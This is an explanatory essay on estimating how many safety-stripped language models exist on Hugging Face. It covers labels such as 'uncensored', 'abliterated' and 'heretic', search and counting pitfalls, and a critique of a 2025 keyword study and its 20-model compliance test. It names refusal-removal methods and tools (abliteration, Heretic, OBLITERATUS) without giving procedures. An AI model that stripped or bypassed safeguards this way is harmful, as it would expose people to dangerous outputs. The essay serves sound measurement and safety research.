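# Counting safety-stripped AI models by their names, tags and model cards

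## What a model hub records, and how a count by label works

A safety-stripped model is a language model that someone has deliberately altered to remove or weaken its trained refusal of harmful requests. They do this by changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. This is possible because many developers release their models with open weights, which anyone can download and then train or edit further. The developer has usually trained the model to refuse some requests, such as those for help making a weapon, but further changes to the weights can undo the refusals along with anything else the model learned. A model made from another is called a derivative model. People make most derivatives for reasons unrelated to refusals, such as adapting a model to a language or profession, merging two models, or compressing one to run on a home computer.

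People publish derivatives on model hubs, which are websites that store models for download. The largest is Hugging Face. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (González, Franch and colleagues, 2025, since updated) counted 2,929,425 models there on 31 May 2026. The hub does not require uploaders to declare that a model is safety-stripped, and running harmful test prompts through millions of models would cost far too much. Researchers therefore count labels, which are words such as "uncensored" or "abliterated" in a model's name, tags or description that state or imply that its refusals are gone. Counting labels is cheap and anyone can repeat it, but nearly all the evidence comes from the uploader.

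### What a repository carries

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository, a page that holds the model's files. The repository's identifier is the owner's account name followed by a name the owner chose, as in "some-user/some-model-7b". No standard governs the choice. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) found 148 patterns for composing a name, and no check that would catch typing errors.

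The owner may add a model card, a text file that describes the model, with a block of structured metadata at the top. The block can list the licence, the training datasets and tags, which are short keywords. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, a guide for uploaders, people can invent any tag they like, such as "finance", while the hub computes others, such as the supported software library. "Uncensored" is a tag that uploaders choose.

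In the same block, the uploader can declare a base model, the model this one derives from. The hub then infers whether the derivative is a fine-tune (a version with further training), an adapter (a small add-on set of weights), a merge, or a quantized (compressed) version, though the uploader can override this. Readers can trace a model's lineage by following these declarations from page to page. The field dates from November 2023, as González and colleagues note, so older models have a declared parent only if somebody added one later.

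"Not-For-All-Audiences" is also just a tag. Visitors must click through a message to reach a page that has it. The tag concerns the audience, not refusals, so uploaders may well set it on an explicit image generator and may leave it off a stripped language model.

| Field | Who supplies it | Can it be empty? |
|---|---|---|
| Owner and name | Uploader | No |
| Tags | Uploader, with additions by the hub | Yes, for the uploader's part |
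| Model card text | Uploader, or software that fills in a template | Yes |
| Base model | Uploader; the hub infers the type of relation | Yes |
| Creation date | Hub | No, but the earliest date is 2 March 2022, when the hub began storing them |
| Downloads | Hub | No, though the figure may be zero |
| Not-For-All-Audiences | Uploader | Yes |

Download figures don't depend on the uploader's honesty, but they have other problems. The usual figure covers only the last 30 days. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts requests for particular files, most often a configuration file. For GGUF, a file format common among compressed models, it counts every file, so copying a whole repository with ten GGUF files counts as ten downloads. Software also downloads models that nobody then uses. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a manuscript under anonymous review that traces the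 hub's download history, gives the example of vLLM, a program for running models, whose automated tests repeatedly download one small, outdated model.

### What the hub's searches match

Researchers can look for labels in three ways, and each gives a different set of results. The name search in Hugging Face's API returns every model whose identifier contains a given string. The identifier includes the owner's name, so a search for "uncensored" would return every model from an account called "uncensored-lab", whatever the model was. The search also matches parts of words, so searching for "censored" also returns models labelled "uncensored".

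The tag filter checks only tags. A filter with several tags returns only the models that match all of them, as in the example in Hugging Face's *Search the Hub*, which combines a task, a dataset and a software library. Someone who wants models tagged either "uncensored" or "abliterated" therefore has to run two queries and merge the lists.

Hugging Face's *Full-text search* indexes the text of all model cards. Meilisearch, the company behind the search engine, writes that Hugging Face needed a search that would tolerate typing errors. This tolerance helps people who are browsing, but it may add near-spellings to a count. A count of cards containing the word "uncensored" would also include a card that reads "this is not an uncensored model".

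A researcher can avoid these quirks by downloading the cards and searching them offline. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models. They downloaded the metadata in lists of up to 1,000 models, and it filled about 500 megabytes. The cards required a separate request for each model and brought the total to around 10 gigabytes. That is manageable, but it is reason enough to limit a quick count to names and tags.

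### The steps of a count

To count models by label, a researcher first chooses search terms. A short list misses some safety-stripped models, but a broad one also returns models that still have their safeguards. For example, "roleplay" describes a use, and many role-playing models refuse harmful requests as their developers intended. The researcher then treats every repository the search returns as a candidate, removes duplicates and obvious errors, classifies the rest and reports a number.

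The count can change a lot between the second step and the last, as González and colleagues found when they used the same hub to count models for software engineering. They searched for the names of 146 tasks. Three of these, debugging, logging and coding, produced almost 90% of the matches. Many of those matches were spurious, such as "debug: None", which is a setting, and "import logging", which is a line of program code. Stock text also caused errors. The phrase "use case generation" appeared in the standard risk section of many cards for Google's Gemma models, where it had nothing to do with the software task of that name. Searches of cards for words about safety or censorship are likely to have the same problem, because developers' own risk sections use those words.

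Duplicates were just as common. In a snapshot from March 2025, after the team removed the spurious matches, only 52.11% of the remaining models had a card of their own; the others had cards nearly identical to an earlier one. One card had 715 near-copies. The team kept the earliest card in each group, which left 18,117 candidates in the May 2026 snapshot. They then used a language model, Google's Gemini, to check from the descriptions whether each candidate served software engineering. Only 5,027, or 28%, passed this check.

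The team compared Gemini's judgements with human ones on 366 models that it had not used to develop the instructions. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. But Gemini and the humans read the same descriptions, so the test could not detect false ones. A more direct check for safety-stripped models is to send a model harmful test prompts and record its compliance rate, the share that it answers instead of refusing. This takes far more computing than reading a card, so it is practical mainly for samples.

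The final report needs to give the date of the count, because repositories can become inaccessible. During the study by Ajibode and colleagues, 95 of their 52,227 repositories did.

### Repositories, originals and distinct weights

Most studies count repositories, because that is what a search returns. A repository may hold an original, which is a newly modified model, or a repackaged copy, which is someone else's model in another file format or in compressed form. Suppose one person strips a model and uploads it, a second uploads the same files under another account, and a third publishes a compressed version. The hub now has three repositories, one original and two distinct sets of weights, because the second upload is identical to the first but compression changed the numbers in the third.

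These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. The count of originals measures how often people strip models, while the count of repositories also reflects how eagerly others redistribute the results. Hugging Face pushes the repository count up by suggesting that uploaders put quantized versions in a separate repository and link it to the first through the base-model field. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family of one IBM model and found that the base model had eighteen direct descendants, five of them fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* describes a growing layer of intermediaries who mainly compress, adapt and repackage models.

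Separating originals from copies has become easier where uploaders fill in the base-model field. According to Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026), the hub added a "Base only" switch to its models page on 28 May 2026, which hides every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantized version. The switch can't be used to count stripped models, because they are derivatives and are hidden too. Filtering by a single type of relation is more helpful because it can list fine-tunes without their quantized copies, though it still misses copies whose uploaders didn't declare a base model.

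A count of repositories also does not measure use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million. Those 851,000 accounted for 97.6% of all downloads, so more than half the repositories on the hub accounted for the remaining 2.4%.

### Precision, recall and the correction

Precision and recall measure the errors in a count. Precision is the share of counted repositories that are safety-stripped, and recall is the share of all safety-stripped repositories that the count includes.

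Suppose a hub has 1,000 models, of which 100 are stripped, and a search returns 90 models, of which 60 are stripped. Precision, the share of returned models that are stripped, is 60/90, or 67%. Recall, the share of stripped models that the search returned, is 60/100, or 60%. The total of 90 is close to the true 100 only because the 30 false matches happen to offset most of the 40 misses, so a plausible total is not evidence that the search works.

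If both quantities are known, the correction is simple. Count times precision gives the number of stripped models that the search found, and dividing by recall scales this up to all that exist:

true number = count × precision / recall

In the example, 90 × 0.67 / 0.60 gives about 100. With the same count and precision but a recall of 0.30, the result would be about 200.

Researchers can estimate precision fairly easily by checking a random sample of the candidates. About 384 are enough for a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, and Ajibode and colleagues used that sample size for their manual checks. Recall is much harder to estimate because the missed models are among the millions that the search did not return. If one in every 1,000 of those were stripped, which is about 2,900 models on a hub of 2.9 million repositories, a random sample of 384 would contain none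 about two times in three. Finding none in the sample would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as 23,000 missed models. Without another way to find stripped models that carry no label, researchers can only guess the recall in the formula.

Trends in the count have the same problem. Suppose the number of stripped models stays at 200 and precision stays at 67%, but recall rises from 30% to 60% because more uploaders start using a word on the researcher's list. The count would double from 90 to 180. Uploaders' vocabulary has changed since 2023, so this problem could distort any comparison between years.

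### How much uploaders document

Studies of documentation habits show how often uploaders leave out basic facts, though they cannot supply the missing recall. The most detailed is by Ajibode and colleagues, but its data are old, dating from 17 March 2024. They began with 196,211 language models and kept the 52,227 whose base model they could identify. For each, they looked for any indication of the variant type, such as "finetuned", "4bit" or "distilled". They found one in 12.75% of names, 5.63% of tags and 19.22% of configuration files, where the entries recorded only numerical precision. For 70.72% of the releases, they found none in any of the three places.

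That figure covers all kinds of variant, and none of the 14 indicators had to do with refusals, so it does not show that labels catch only 29% of stripped models. Someone who uploads a stripped model often wants people to find it, and a label saying it is stripped attracts them more than "finetuned" would. Other uploaders have reason to leave the label off. The figure is also too high in one respect, because the team did not search the text of the model cards, and perhaps too low in another, because it had already dropped the 73% of models whose base it could not identify.

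The share of models without a card was 33% in the 2024 study and has barely changed in newer data. In March 2025, González and colleagues found no card for 31.17% of 1,533,973 models of all types and an empty card for another 0.31%. Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67.04% of their 1.86 million models, also of all types. About a third of the hub's models therefore have no card text to search, and a label can appear only in their names or tags.

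Even when a model has a card, the card may contain little information. The median card in Laufer and colleagues' data was 238 words long, and they found that cards get shorter from parent to derivative and rely more on templates and automatic text. This matters here because stripped models are derivatives, and their repackaged copies are one step further removed from the parent.

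## How the labels changed from 2023 to 2026

Uploaders have adopted a new prominent label roughly once a year since 2023. The first was "uncensored", which describes a result. "Abliterated", which refers to a technique, followed in 2024, and "heretic", the name of a piece of software, followed in late 2025. A search for a fixed list of labels misses models that carry only newer ones, so it can find a smaller share of safety-stripped models each year, even if uploaders label their models as diligently as before.

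### "Uncensored" and its early rivals

In spring 2023 uploaders had not yet settled on a word for safety-stripped models. By 12 April anon8231489123 had published the dataset "ShareGPT_Vicuna_unfiltered". In the hub discussion thread *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked for a model based on this dataset because it had fewer "as an AI model" responses. The reply pointed to "vicuna-13b-free", an existing model trained on an earlier version of the dataset. "Free" would be a poor search term because it also appears in names unrelated to refusals.

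"Uncensored" was the label that lasted. The developer Eric Hartford uploaded the first files of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* on 9 May 2023, according to its commit history. This was an early use of the suffix, though not necessarily the first. The model also has the tag "uncensored", so both a name search and a tag search would find it. Its training dataset, however, has "unfiltered" in its name.

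From the start, the label "uncensored" didn't specify how a model had been made to refuse less. Hartford's model card, which QuantFactory's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored-GGUF* reproduces, describes a training set without the responses that contained "alignment / moralizing", so Hartford kept refusals out of the training data. The same label can also be used for a finished chatbot whose refusals were removed later, and a researcher who sees only the label can't tell which method was used.

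Other models were uncensored but did not have the word in their names. In *Dolphin*, the card for "dolphin-llama-13b", Hartford wrote "This model is uncensored" and described similar filtering. The hosting service Featherless gives 2 July 2023 as the publication date in its listing *dphn/dolphin-llama-13b* (2023). People who knew the Dolphin family did not need the label in the name, but a search for "uncensored" would find the model only if it included card text.

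A researcher can get round this by collecting everything from particular accounts. 10a Labs crawled all the repositories of 15 prolific producers, as well as searching for keywords, for *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), its study of how people produce and redistribute such models. But lists of accounts go out of date too. The same Dolphin model has appeared under the account names "cognitivecomputations" and "dphn".

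### "Abliterated", the name of a method

A year after the WizardLM upload, a user called failspy published a model with "abliterated" in its name. Featherless dates it to 7 May 2024 in its listing *failspy/Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024). The word refers to editing a model's weights directly to suppress refusals, without the retraining that Hartford used.

failspy chose it to make that distinction. *Meta Llama 3 8B Instruct abliterated v3*, a re-upload of a later version, includes failspy's explanation: the word combines "ablate" and "obliterated", and failspy made it up to separate the model from "uncensored" fine-tunes.

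This changed what a researcher could infer from a label. "Abliterated" implies that somebody altered a model that used to refuse requests, which is close to the definition of a safety-stripped model, but it is weaker evidence that the model stopped refusing. In the *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, failspy warned that the model might still refuse or lecture the user. The label is therefore more reliable for counting deliberate modifications than for counting models that comply with harmful requests.

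The card also shows how a search for older terms can miss a model described with a newer word. Its metadata has no tags, and its opening summary says the weights were changed to "inhibit" refusal, without using "uncensored". Other uploaders used both "abliterated" and "uncensored". For example, the card for mlabonne's *Qwen3-8B-abliterated* calls it "an uncensored version" of the original. A researcher using a list of terms from 2023 would find that model by searching cards but not by searching names.

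Older methods and their labels remained in use alongside "abliterated". In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 548 abliterated models in data up to 1 July 2025, and 1,620 that developers had trained or fine-tuned on uncensored data. Searching for "abliterated" alone would have missed most of the newly modified models at that time.

### "Heretic", the name of a tool

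Heretic is software that automates abliteration. ecosyste.ms (2025), an index of open-source code, has a record of Heretic's repository dated 21 September 2025. 10a Labs found no models made with Heretic on Hugging Face in October and 132 originals in November.

The tool also automates part of the labeling. According to Heretic's *model upload* guide, the software suggests a name ending in "-heretic" and automatically adds four tags: "heretic", "uncensored", "decensored" and "abliterated". askalgore's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-heretic* has all four. A search for the tag "uncensored" would still find this model, but a search for that word in model names would not.

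Automatic tags make counts of single words harder to interpret. One upload counts toward all four words, so adding the four totals together counts the model four times. The tag "uncensored" could also become more common in 2026 without any uploader choosing it, and totals for "abliterated" now include models whose uploaders may never have typed the word.

The name does not reliably identify the tool either, because uploaders can change the suggested name. s3nh's *fable-traces-abliterated* has the older label in its name, but its card describes a "decensored version" made using Heretic. Heretic's organisation page lists another model with no label in its name. Counting names that contain "heretic" therefore underestimates the number of models made with the tool.

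### Compound names and brands in 2026

Some words that spread with these tools were already in use. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for "decensor" and words beginning with "unrestrict" in a collection that ended on 9 September 2025. Heretic made "decensored" a default label on uploads.

Uploaders also combine labels. The card for *Qwen3 8B* is titled "Qwen3 8B - Heretic (Abliterated)", which gives both the tool and the method. The text below adds the claimed result by recommending the model as an "uncensored" component for generating images. Combining labels makes a model easy to find, but it is another reason the separate totals for each word overlap.

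Newer names look more like brands. *Gemma4 e4b abliterlitics* compares versions of one Google model under names that include "Abliterix", "Apostate" and "Obliterated". A search for "abliterat" finds "abliterated" but misses "Abliterix" and "Obliterated". The shorter "abliter" would catch "Abliterix", but no variant of either search term would catch "Apostate".

The label "obliterated" comes partly from another tool, OBLITERATUS. The card of 0xSojalSec's *Ornith-1.5-9B-OBLITERATED* describes an "abliterated version" made with that software. The article *obliterated models explained* lists models from a single profile that use the same suffix, based on Qwen, Gemma, DeepSeek and GPT-2 XL. OpenAI released GPT-2 XL in 2019, before developers routinely trained language models to refuse requests, so it had little or no refusal training to remove. For this model, the suffix indicates whose collection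 it belongs to more clearly than it describes a change in behaviour.

### How copies multiply a label

Repackagers usually keep the original model's name and add the file format. QuantFactory added "GGUF" to the name of Hartford's WizardLM model and copied its "uncensored" tag and its card. A search by name, tag or card would return both repositories, although only one person had modified the model.

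Copies of models began to appear under the same label almost as soon as the label itself did. *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*, the page for a copy that works with software from 19 May 2023, lists three repositories for one model, two with compressed versions and one with an uncompressed version for further conversion. By the time of 10a Labs' study, each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies. If every copy keeps the original's name, each newly labelled model adds an average of 3.4 search results.

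The number of copies per original varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, an average of more than nine each. If a producer that popular adopts a new word, the word will spread across the hub much faster than the practice of stripping models. Labels can also attract copies. 10a Labs found that one redistributor, which made 936 copies, chose models by searching their metadata for such keywords. That account would have been less likely to copy an unlabelled original, so repository counts overstate the labelled share of the population.

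Copies also make it harder to tell when a label was in use. The GGUF format appeared in August 2023, so QuantFactory's copy must be at least three months newer than the WizardLM original. A chart based on creation dates would show it as a new "uncensored" model. The number of models with an old label can therefore keep growing after people have stopped using that label for new work.

A copied model card can make a quantized copy look like a newly stripped model. FoPlayerBlock's *Qwen3-14B-heretic-GGUF* is a quantized version, but its card includes Heretic's standard sentence about a "decensored version" made using the tool. Someone who classifies repositories by that sentence alone would count this one as a separately stripped model.

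### What a fixed list misses

The table applies two search lists to the examples above. The first contains only "uncensored", and the second is Sokhansanj's list of 18 terms, which includes "abliterat" but not "heretic". Both columns cover only names.

| Word in the name | Date of example | What it refers to | Found by "uncensored"? | Found by the 18 terms? | Older label elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
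| Uncensored | May 2023 | Claimed result | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Dolphin | July 2023 | Model family | No | No | "Uncensored" in the card |
| Abliterated | May 2024 | Method | No | Yes | No tags |
| Heretic | From November 2025 | Tool | No | No | Three automatic tags |
| Obliterated | 2026 | Tool or brand | No | No | "Abliterated" in the card |

How many models an old word list misses depends on which fields the researcher searches. Sokhansanj also searched tags and cards, so the same list would still find a Heretic upload that kept its automatic tags. A researcher who searched only names would miss the upload unless its name also contained an older word. Old lists missed more models after the change from "uncensored" to "abliterated", because in 2024 no software routinely added the "uncensored" label.

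Of the three large studies, Lin and colleagues listed 15 terms, Sokhansanj listed 18, and 10a Labs listed 43 that strongly suggest a stripped model plus 12 whose meaning depends on context. A list's length is only a rough guide to its coverage. Four pairs in Sokhansanj's list differ only by a hyphen, as in "no-filter" and "nofilter", which leaves 14 distinct expressions. None of the 14 would match a name that used "unleashed".

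Only 10a Labs reports using Chinese and Japanese terms. Sokhansanj's list is entirely English, and so are the examples Lin and colleagues give, such as "lewd" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). English searches can find models that Chinese or Japanese uploaders give English labels in their names, but not those whose uploaders describe the change only in their own language.

An outdated list of search words can also create a false trend. Sokhansanj saw growth slow in 2025 and suggested that developers were releasing fewer notable base models. The count would have slowed in the same way if uploaders had switched to words outside the list. "Heretic" can't explain that slowdown, because its first recorded uploads came two months after the data ended, but it could easily distort a later count that used the same list.

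### More stripping or only new names

A new label can spread because more people strip models or because the same people change their wording. The figures from 10a Labs point to at least some real growth after Heretic appeared. In November 2025, Heretic accounted for 132 originals, or 55.5% of a total of about 238, so about 106 were made in other ways. The average total for the previous 22 months was about 89 a month. If existing producers had just switched to Heretic, output from other methods should have fallen below that average, but it was higher.

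This comparison is rough because a 22-month average hides any rise during 2025, and output just before November may have been well above 106. The number of producers is further evidence. It grew from about 640 to more than 1,055 in the four and a half months after the tool's release, roughly three times as fast as before. Existing producers changing their wording would not explain that growth unless many also opened new accounts.

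But better labelling could account for part of the increase. Heretic adds a label automatically, which users can remove, whereas uploaders previously had to remember to add one themselves. 10a Labs might have missed some of the models it found after November if their makers had written the model cards themselves. It did not measure recall, so the size of this effect is unknown.

To help separate renaming from growth, researchers could search two snapshots of the hub with both an old and a new list of search terms, keep only originals, and count each model once however many labels it had. If "heretic" rose while "abliterated" fell by the same amount, the total would stay flat and renaming would be the likely explanation. Sokhansanj stored the results for each term separately, which makes this comparison possible.

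It would also help to track whether producers active before November 2025 published more models or only changed the names. Commit histories could show which labels people added to old repositories. Hartford updated the WizardLM card four times in its first four days, so a card's current wording may be newer than the repository.

None of these checks would find models that had no label in either period. To find those, researchers would need to take random samples of derivatives from before and after the change, regardless of label, and measure each model's compliance rate. If the stripped share stayed the same while the labelled share rose, uploaders would have become better at labelling. Researchers could keep the samples manageable by limiting them to the model families that people strip most often.

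## The 2025 keyword search that found 8,608 repositories

The list of 18 terms that lacks "heretic" comes from *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, which Bahrad Sokhansanj of Drexel University published in the journal Future Internet in October 2025. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for the terms in names, tags and model cards and counted 8,608 repositories. The article's conclusion describes them as "modified to weaken or remove alignment safeguards". Alignment here means the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. The search shows only that each repository matched at least one term and passed a filter for the type of model. Sokhansanj tested how 20 of them behave.

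### The 18 terms

Twelve of the 18 terms refer to a missing restriction. Five are "uncensored", "decensor", "unrestrict\*", "unfilter\*" and "abliterat\*". The asterisk stands for any ending, so "abliterat\*" covers both "abliterated" and "abliteration". Four combine "no" with "filter" or "safe", each with and without a hyphen: "nofilter", "no-filter", "nosafe" and "no-safe". Three concern alignment: "dealign", "de-align" and "unalign\*". The remaining six terms are "role-play", "roleplay", "unsafe", "freed", "unlock\*" and "jailbreak\*".

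Some of these terms indicate fairly directly that a model's refusals have been removed, especially "uncensored", "decensor" and "abliterat\*". Others, such as "roleplay", are much weaker indicators. "Unsafe" and "jailbreak" also appear in descriptions of models that detect harmful text or attacks, and "unlock" is a common promotional word that may refer to almost anything on a model card.

Short search terms can also match by accident, because the hub's name search matches parts of words. "No-safe" is part of "no-safetensors", which an uploader might write about a repository without files in the common safetensors format. "De-align" is part of "code-align", and "freed" is part of "freedom".

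The match with "freedom" almost certainly affected the count. The September 2025 preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild* ranks FreedomIntelligence, a research group known for medical language models, eleventh among accounts in the dataset by number of repositories and ninth by downloads. A name search for "freed" returns everything the group has uploaded because its account name matches. AlignmentResearch, which ranks sixth by number of repositories, is harder to judge. Its name suggests a group that studies safeguards, which might upload both intact models and models deliberately weakened for experiments.

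How the search handled model cards also matters. Sokhansanj writes that the scraper used HfApi, Hugging Face's Python interface, but does not describe the separate queries for names, tags and cards. The eighth most downloaded account, roleplaiapp, begins with a misspelling of "roleplay". An exact search for "roleplay" would not match that name, but a search that tolerates typos, as the hub's full-text search does, might match every card that mentions the account. The account's repositories could equally have entered the count through another search term.

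Totals for each term would settle most of these doubts. The scraper saved separate results for each term, partly so that people could audit the method, but the article reports only the merged total, so readers can't tell whether "roleplay" contributed fifty repositories or two thousand. If a quarter of the 8,608 repositories matched only loose terms and none of those was stripped, the count would fall to about 6,450. If the share were half, the count would fall to about 4,300. Both shares are hypothetical, but nothing in the article rules them out.

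Sokhansanj acknowledges that the keywords may have missed models with other names. The article's discussion of its limits does not mention the opposite error, counting models that match a keyword but still have their safeguards.

### A filter for the type of model

After merging the lists and removing repeated names, Sokhansanj filtered the repositories to keep models that generate text. The filter consists of six rules, which the program applies in order:

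1. Drop a repository if its declared task belongs to another kind of model, such as generating images or classifying text.
2. Keep it if its declared task is text generation.
3. Keep it if its name or tags contain "gguf", "text-generation" or "causal-lm", a term for models that predict the next word.
4. Drop it if its name or tags contain a string associated with other kinds of model, such as "bert", "t5", "whisper" or "stable-diffusion".
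5. Drop it if its configuration file declares one of those other designs.
6. Keep everything that remains.

Sokhansanj calls the sixth rule conservative because it avoids losing language models with sparse metadata. That is reasonable for recall, but it makes the total larger. The rule resolves doubt about whether a repository holds a language model. None of the six rules concerns refusals, so an ordinary role-playing chatbot with the usual task declaration passes at the second rule.

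The order of the rules probably causes a few wrong inclusions and exclusions. An image generator in GGUF format whose uploader declared no task would pass at the third rule, before the fourth could remove it. The fourth rule could also remove a language model because of its owner's name, since "bert" is part of "robert" and "t5" is part of "gpt5". This can only happen to repositories that the second and third rules did not already keep, which limits the number of such errors. The article gives the total only after filtering, so it is unclear how many repositories the filter removed.

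### Repositories, accounts and downloads

Data collection ended on 9 September 2025, when the hub had more than two million models, so the 8,608 matches made up about 0.4% of them. Sokhansanj did not search other sites that distribute models, such as ModelScope and Civitai, on the grounds that far fewer people use them for language models.

The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, but one account, mradermacher, held 1,593 of them, or 18.5%. The top 20 accounts held 4,647, or 54%. Judging by account names, Sokhansanj thinks most accounts belong to individuals and small teams.

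This concentration is stronger evidence of copying than of stripping. Removing repeated names ensures that a repository returned by several search terms is counted only once, but it leaves in every copy uploaded under a new name. At least 4,609 of the repositories, or 53.5%, contained GGUF files. Some people publish their own work in that format, so not all of these are copies. But the largest account mainly converts other people's models, and all seven of its repositories among the 20 that Sokhansanj tested are GGUF versions. The other 3,999 repositories had no detected GGUF files, but some of them hold models compressed in other formats. The number of originals could be well below half of the 8,608.

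In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, compressed copies make up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of downloads, and Sokhansanj concludes that they are infrastructure and do not reflect what people use. The 10.1% is probably much too low. It comes from a subset of 5,749 repositories, in which any model without a recognised compression level counts as full precision. Repackagers often put "GGUF" in a name without giving the number of bits. The largest account, which received 21.5% of all downloads, did this in all seven of the repositories tested. In a chart in the preprint, GGUF repositories have 24.5 million downloads, while all repositories with a recognised level of 8 bits or fewer have about 3 million. Most GGUF downloads must therefore have been counted as full precision.

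The repositories had 43.1 million downloads in total, excluding 837 with no download figures. For comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million at the time.

Downloads were even more concentrated than repositories. The top 5 accounts had 60.6% of them, the top 10 had 76.8% and the top 20 had 85.8%, according to the body of the article. The abstract instead attributes "over 60%" to the top 5% of providers. It evidently means the top five accounts, because 5% of the 1,303 accounts would be 65, and the top 65 must have at least the 85.8% that the top 20 have. The preprint's abstract and Drexel's catalogue record for *Uncensored AI in the Wild* contain the same slip.

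The journal published a correction on 14 January 2026. According to the summary in Future Internet's *Volume 18, Issue 1* (2026), Sokhansanj asked to add content and one reference to the background section, after a sentence about how little empirical research exists on the safety of open-weight models. The summary mentions no change to the search terms, the totals or the behavioural test. Sokhansanj describes the article as the first large-scale empirical analysis of uncensored open-weight models, although Lin and colleagues had released a study with a larger count in August 2025.

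### Growth and the shift between model families

Sokhansanj charted new repositories by month up to 31 August 2025, leaving out the incomplete final month. The article describes a rising monthly rate, with the strongest growth in the second half of 2024 and an apparent slowdown towards the end.

The chart gives no monthly totals, but a table in the preprint allows a rough estimate. The table divides 7,692 of the 8,608 repositories by model family and date. Of these, 4,570 date from before March 2025 and 3,122 from 1 March onwards. The chart starts in January 2023, so the first group averages about 176 a month over 26 months. The second averages about 490 a month over slightly more than six months. Despite any slowdown in 2025, people were still uploading matching repositories at nearly three times the earlier average.

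Sokhansanj plausibly links the bursts of growth to major model releases, but gets one of the dates wrong. The article places the releases of both Llama 2 and Qwen2 in June and July 2023. Meta released Llama 2 that July, but Alibaba released Qwen2 in June 2024. The article also attributes the slowdown to developers introducing fewer notable base models, which fits poorly with a period when Google released Gemma 3, Alibaba released Qwen3 and OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

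The same table shows how the mix of model families changed:

| Family | Up to 28 February 2025 | From 1 March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 3,004 (65.7%) | 1,405 (45.0%) |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 759 (16.6%) | 1,001 (32.1%) |
| Gemma (Google) | 194 (4.2%) | 372 (11.9%) |
| Mistral | 168 (3.7%) | 104 (3.3%) |
| Phi (Microsoft) | 158 (3.5%) | 44 (1.4%) |
| Other | 287 (6.3%) | 196 (6.3%) |

Llama's share fell by about 20 percentage points because Qwen and Gemma grew faster. The average number of Llama repositories still rose, from about 116 a month to about 220.

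Sokhansanj suggests several reasons for the change, including Qwen's multilingual ability and Gemma's range of sizes. New releases probably account for much of it. Google released Gemma 3 less than two weeks after the dividing date, and Alibaba released Qwen3 at the end of April. In the preprint's count of individual versions, Qwen3 had 499 repositories and Gemma 3 had 199, each about half of its family's total since March.

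Phi's share more than halved mainly because the other families grew. Microsoft introduced Phi in mid-2023, so 158 repositories by February 2025 is about eight a month, and 44 in the following six months is about seven. The falling share therefore doesn't support Sokhansanj's inference that people had found Phi's safeguards hard to remove.

The family labels are approximate. The program inferred them from names, tags and configuration files, and it assigned any repository tagged "llama" to Llama. But "llama" is also the name of a model architecture that other developers have used for models they trained from scratch. Family shares also include copies, so a family's share rises when repackagers copy its models more than others.

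### The test of 20 models

To check whether models in the dataset refuse less, Sokhansanj tested 20 of them and five unmodified models as controls. Sokhansanj used DeepSeek R1, a language model, to draft the harmful prompts, then reviewed and edited them. The set leaves out prompts from well-known safety benchmarks because people may have used those to train models not to refuse. Nearly all the prompts are plain requests, with no trick to get around a refusal.

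OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted each response into one of six categories. Partial and full compliance both counted as compliance, so a vague answer counted the same as a detailed one. Gibberish and technical errors counted as refusals, but they made up only about 3% of the modified models' responses. The modified models complied with 80.0% of prompts on average and the controls with 19.2%.

The article gives a total of 50 prompts, but its appendix lists 49. One model's compliance rate of 39% fits 49 better, since it matches 19 out of 49 but no whole number out of 50. Of the 49, 12 are general, 14 relate to EU rules and 23 to Chinese rules. Some of the Chinese group test political censorship, such as a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A model can answer that without having lost any safeguard against harm. The compliance rate therefore reflects political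 censorship as well as safeguards against harm, and a test without the political prompts could give a different gap.

One control, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, also raises the controls' average. DeepSeek made it by training a Qwen model on output from R1, and it complied with 39% of prompts without further modification. The other four controls averaged about 14%.

Sokhansanj submitted the preprint four days after data collection ended, according to the landing page of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. The preprint reported a smaller gap, 74.1% against 18.8%. It used the same 25 models but a different grader, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained further. For the journal version, Sokhansanj labelled 300 responses by hand and compared five graders with those labels. On whether a response complied, the preprint's grader agreed with Sokhansanj 89.0% of the time and GPT-5 agreed 99.7% of the time.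 The change of grader probably explains why the average for modified models rose by six points. The labels came from one person, but no plausible grading error would close a gap of 60 points.

In the preprint, compliance rates for the modified models ranged from 35% to 96%. For three of them, Sokhansanj also tested the original model. Compliance rose from 4% to 67% for one Qwen model and from 12% to 82% for a larger one, but only from 41% to 59% for the DeepSeek model. The lowest-scoring modified model, at 35%, complied less often than the unmodified DeepSeek model. No single cut-off would separate modified from unmodified models, so anyone who uses prompts to decide whether a repository's model is safety-stripped also needs to test the original model.

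### Why the test does not give the count's precision

Sokhansanj chose the 20 models by a rule that makes them unlikely to represent the 8,608 repositories. Their compliance with about 80% of harmful requests therefore doesn't show that models in all 8,608 repositories would comply at that rate.

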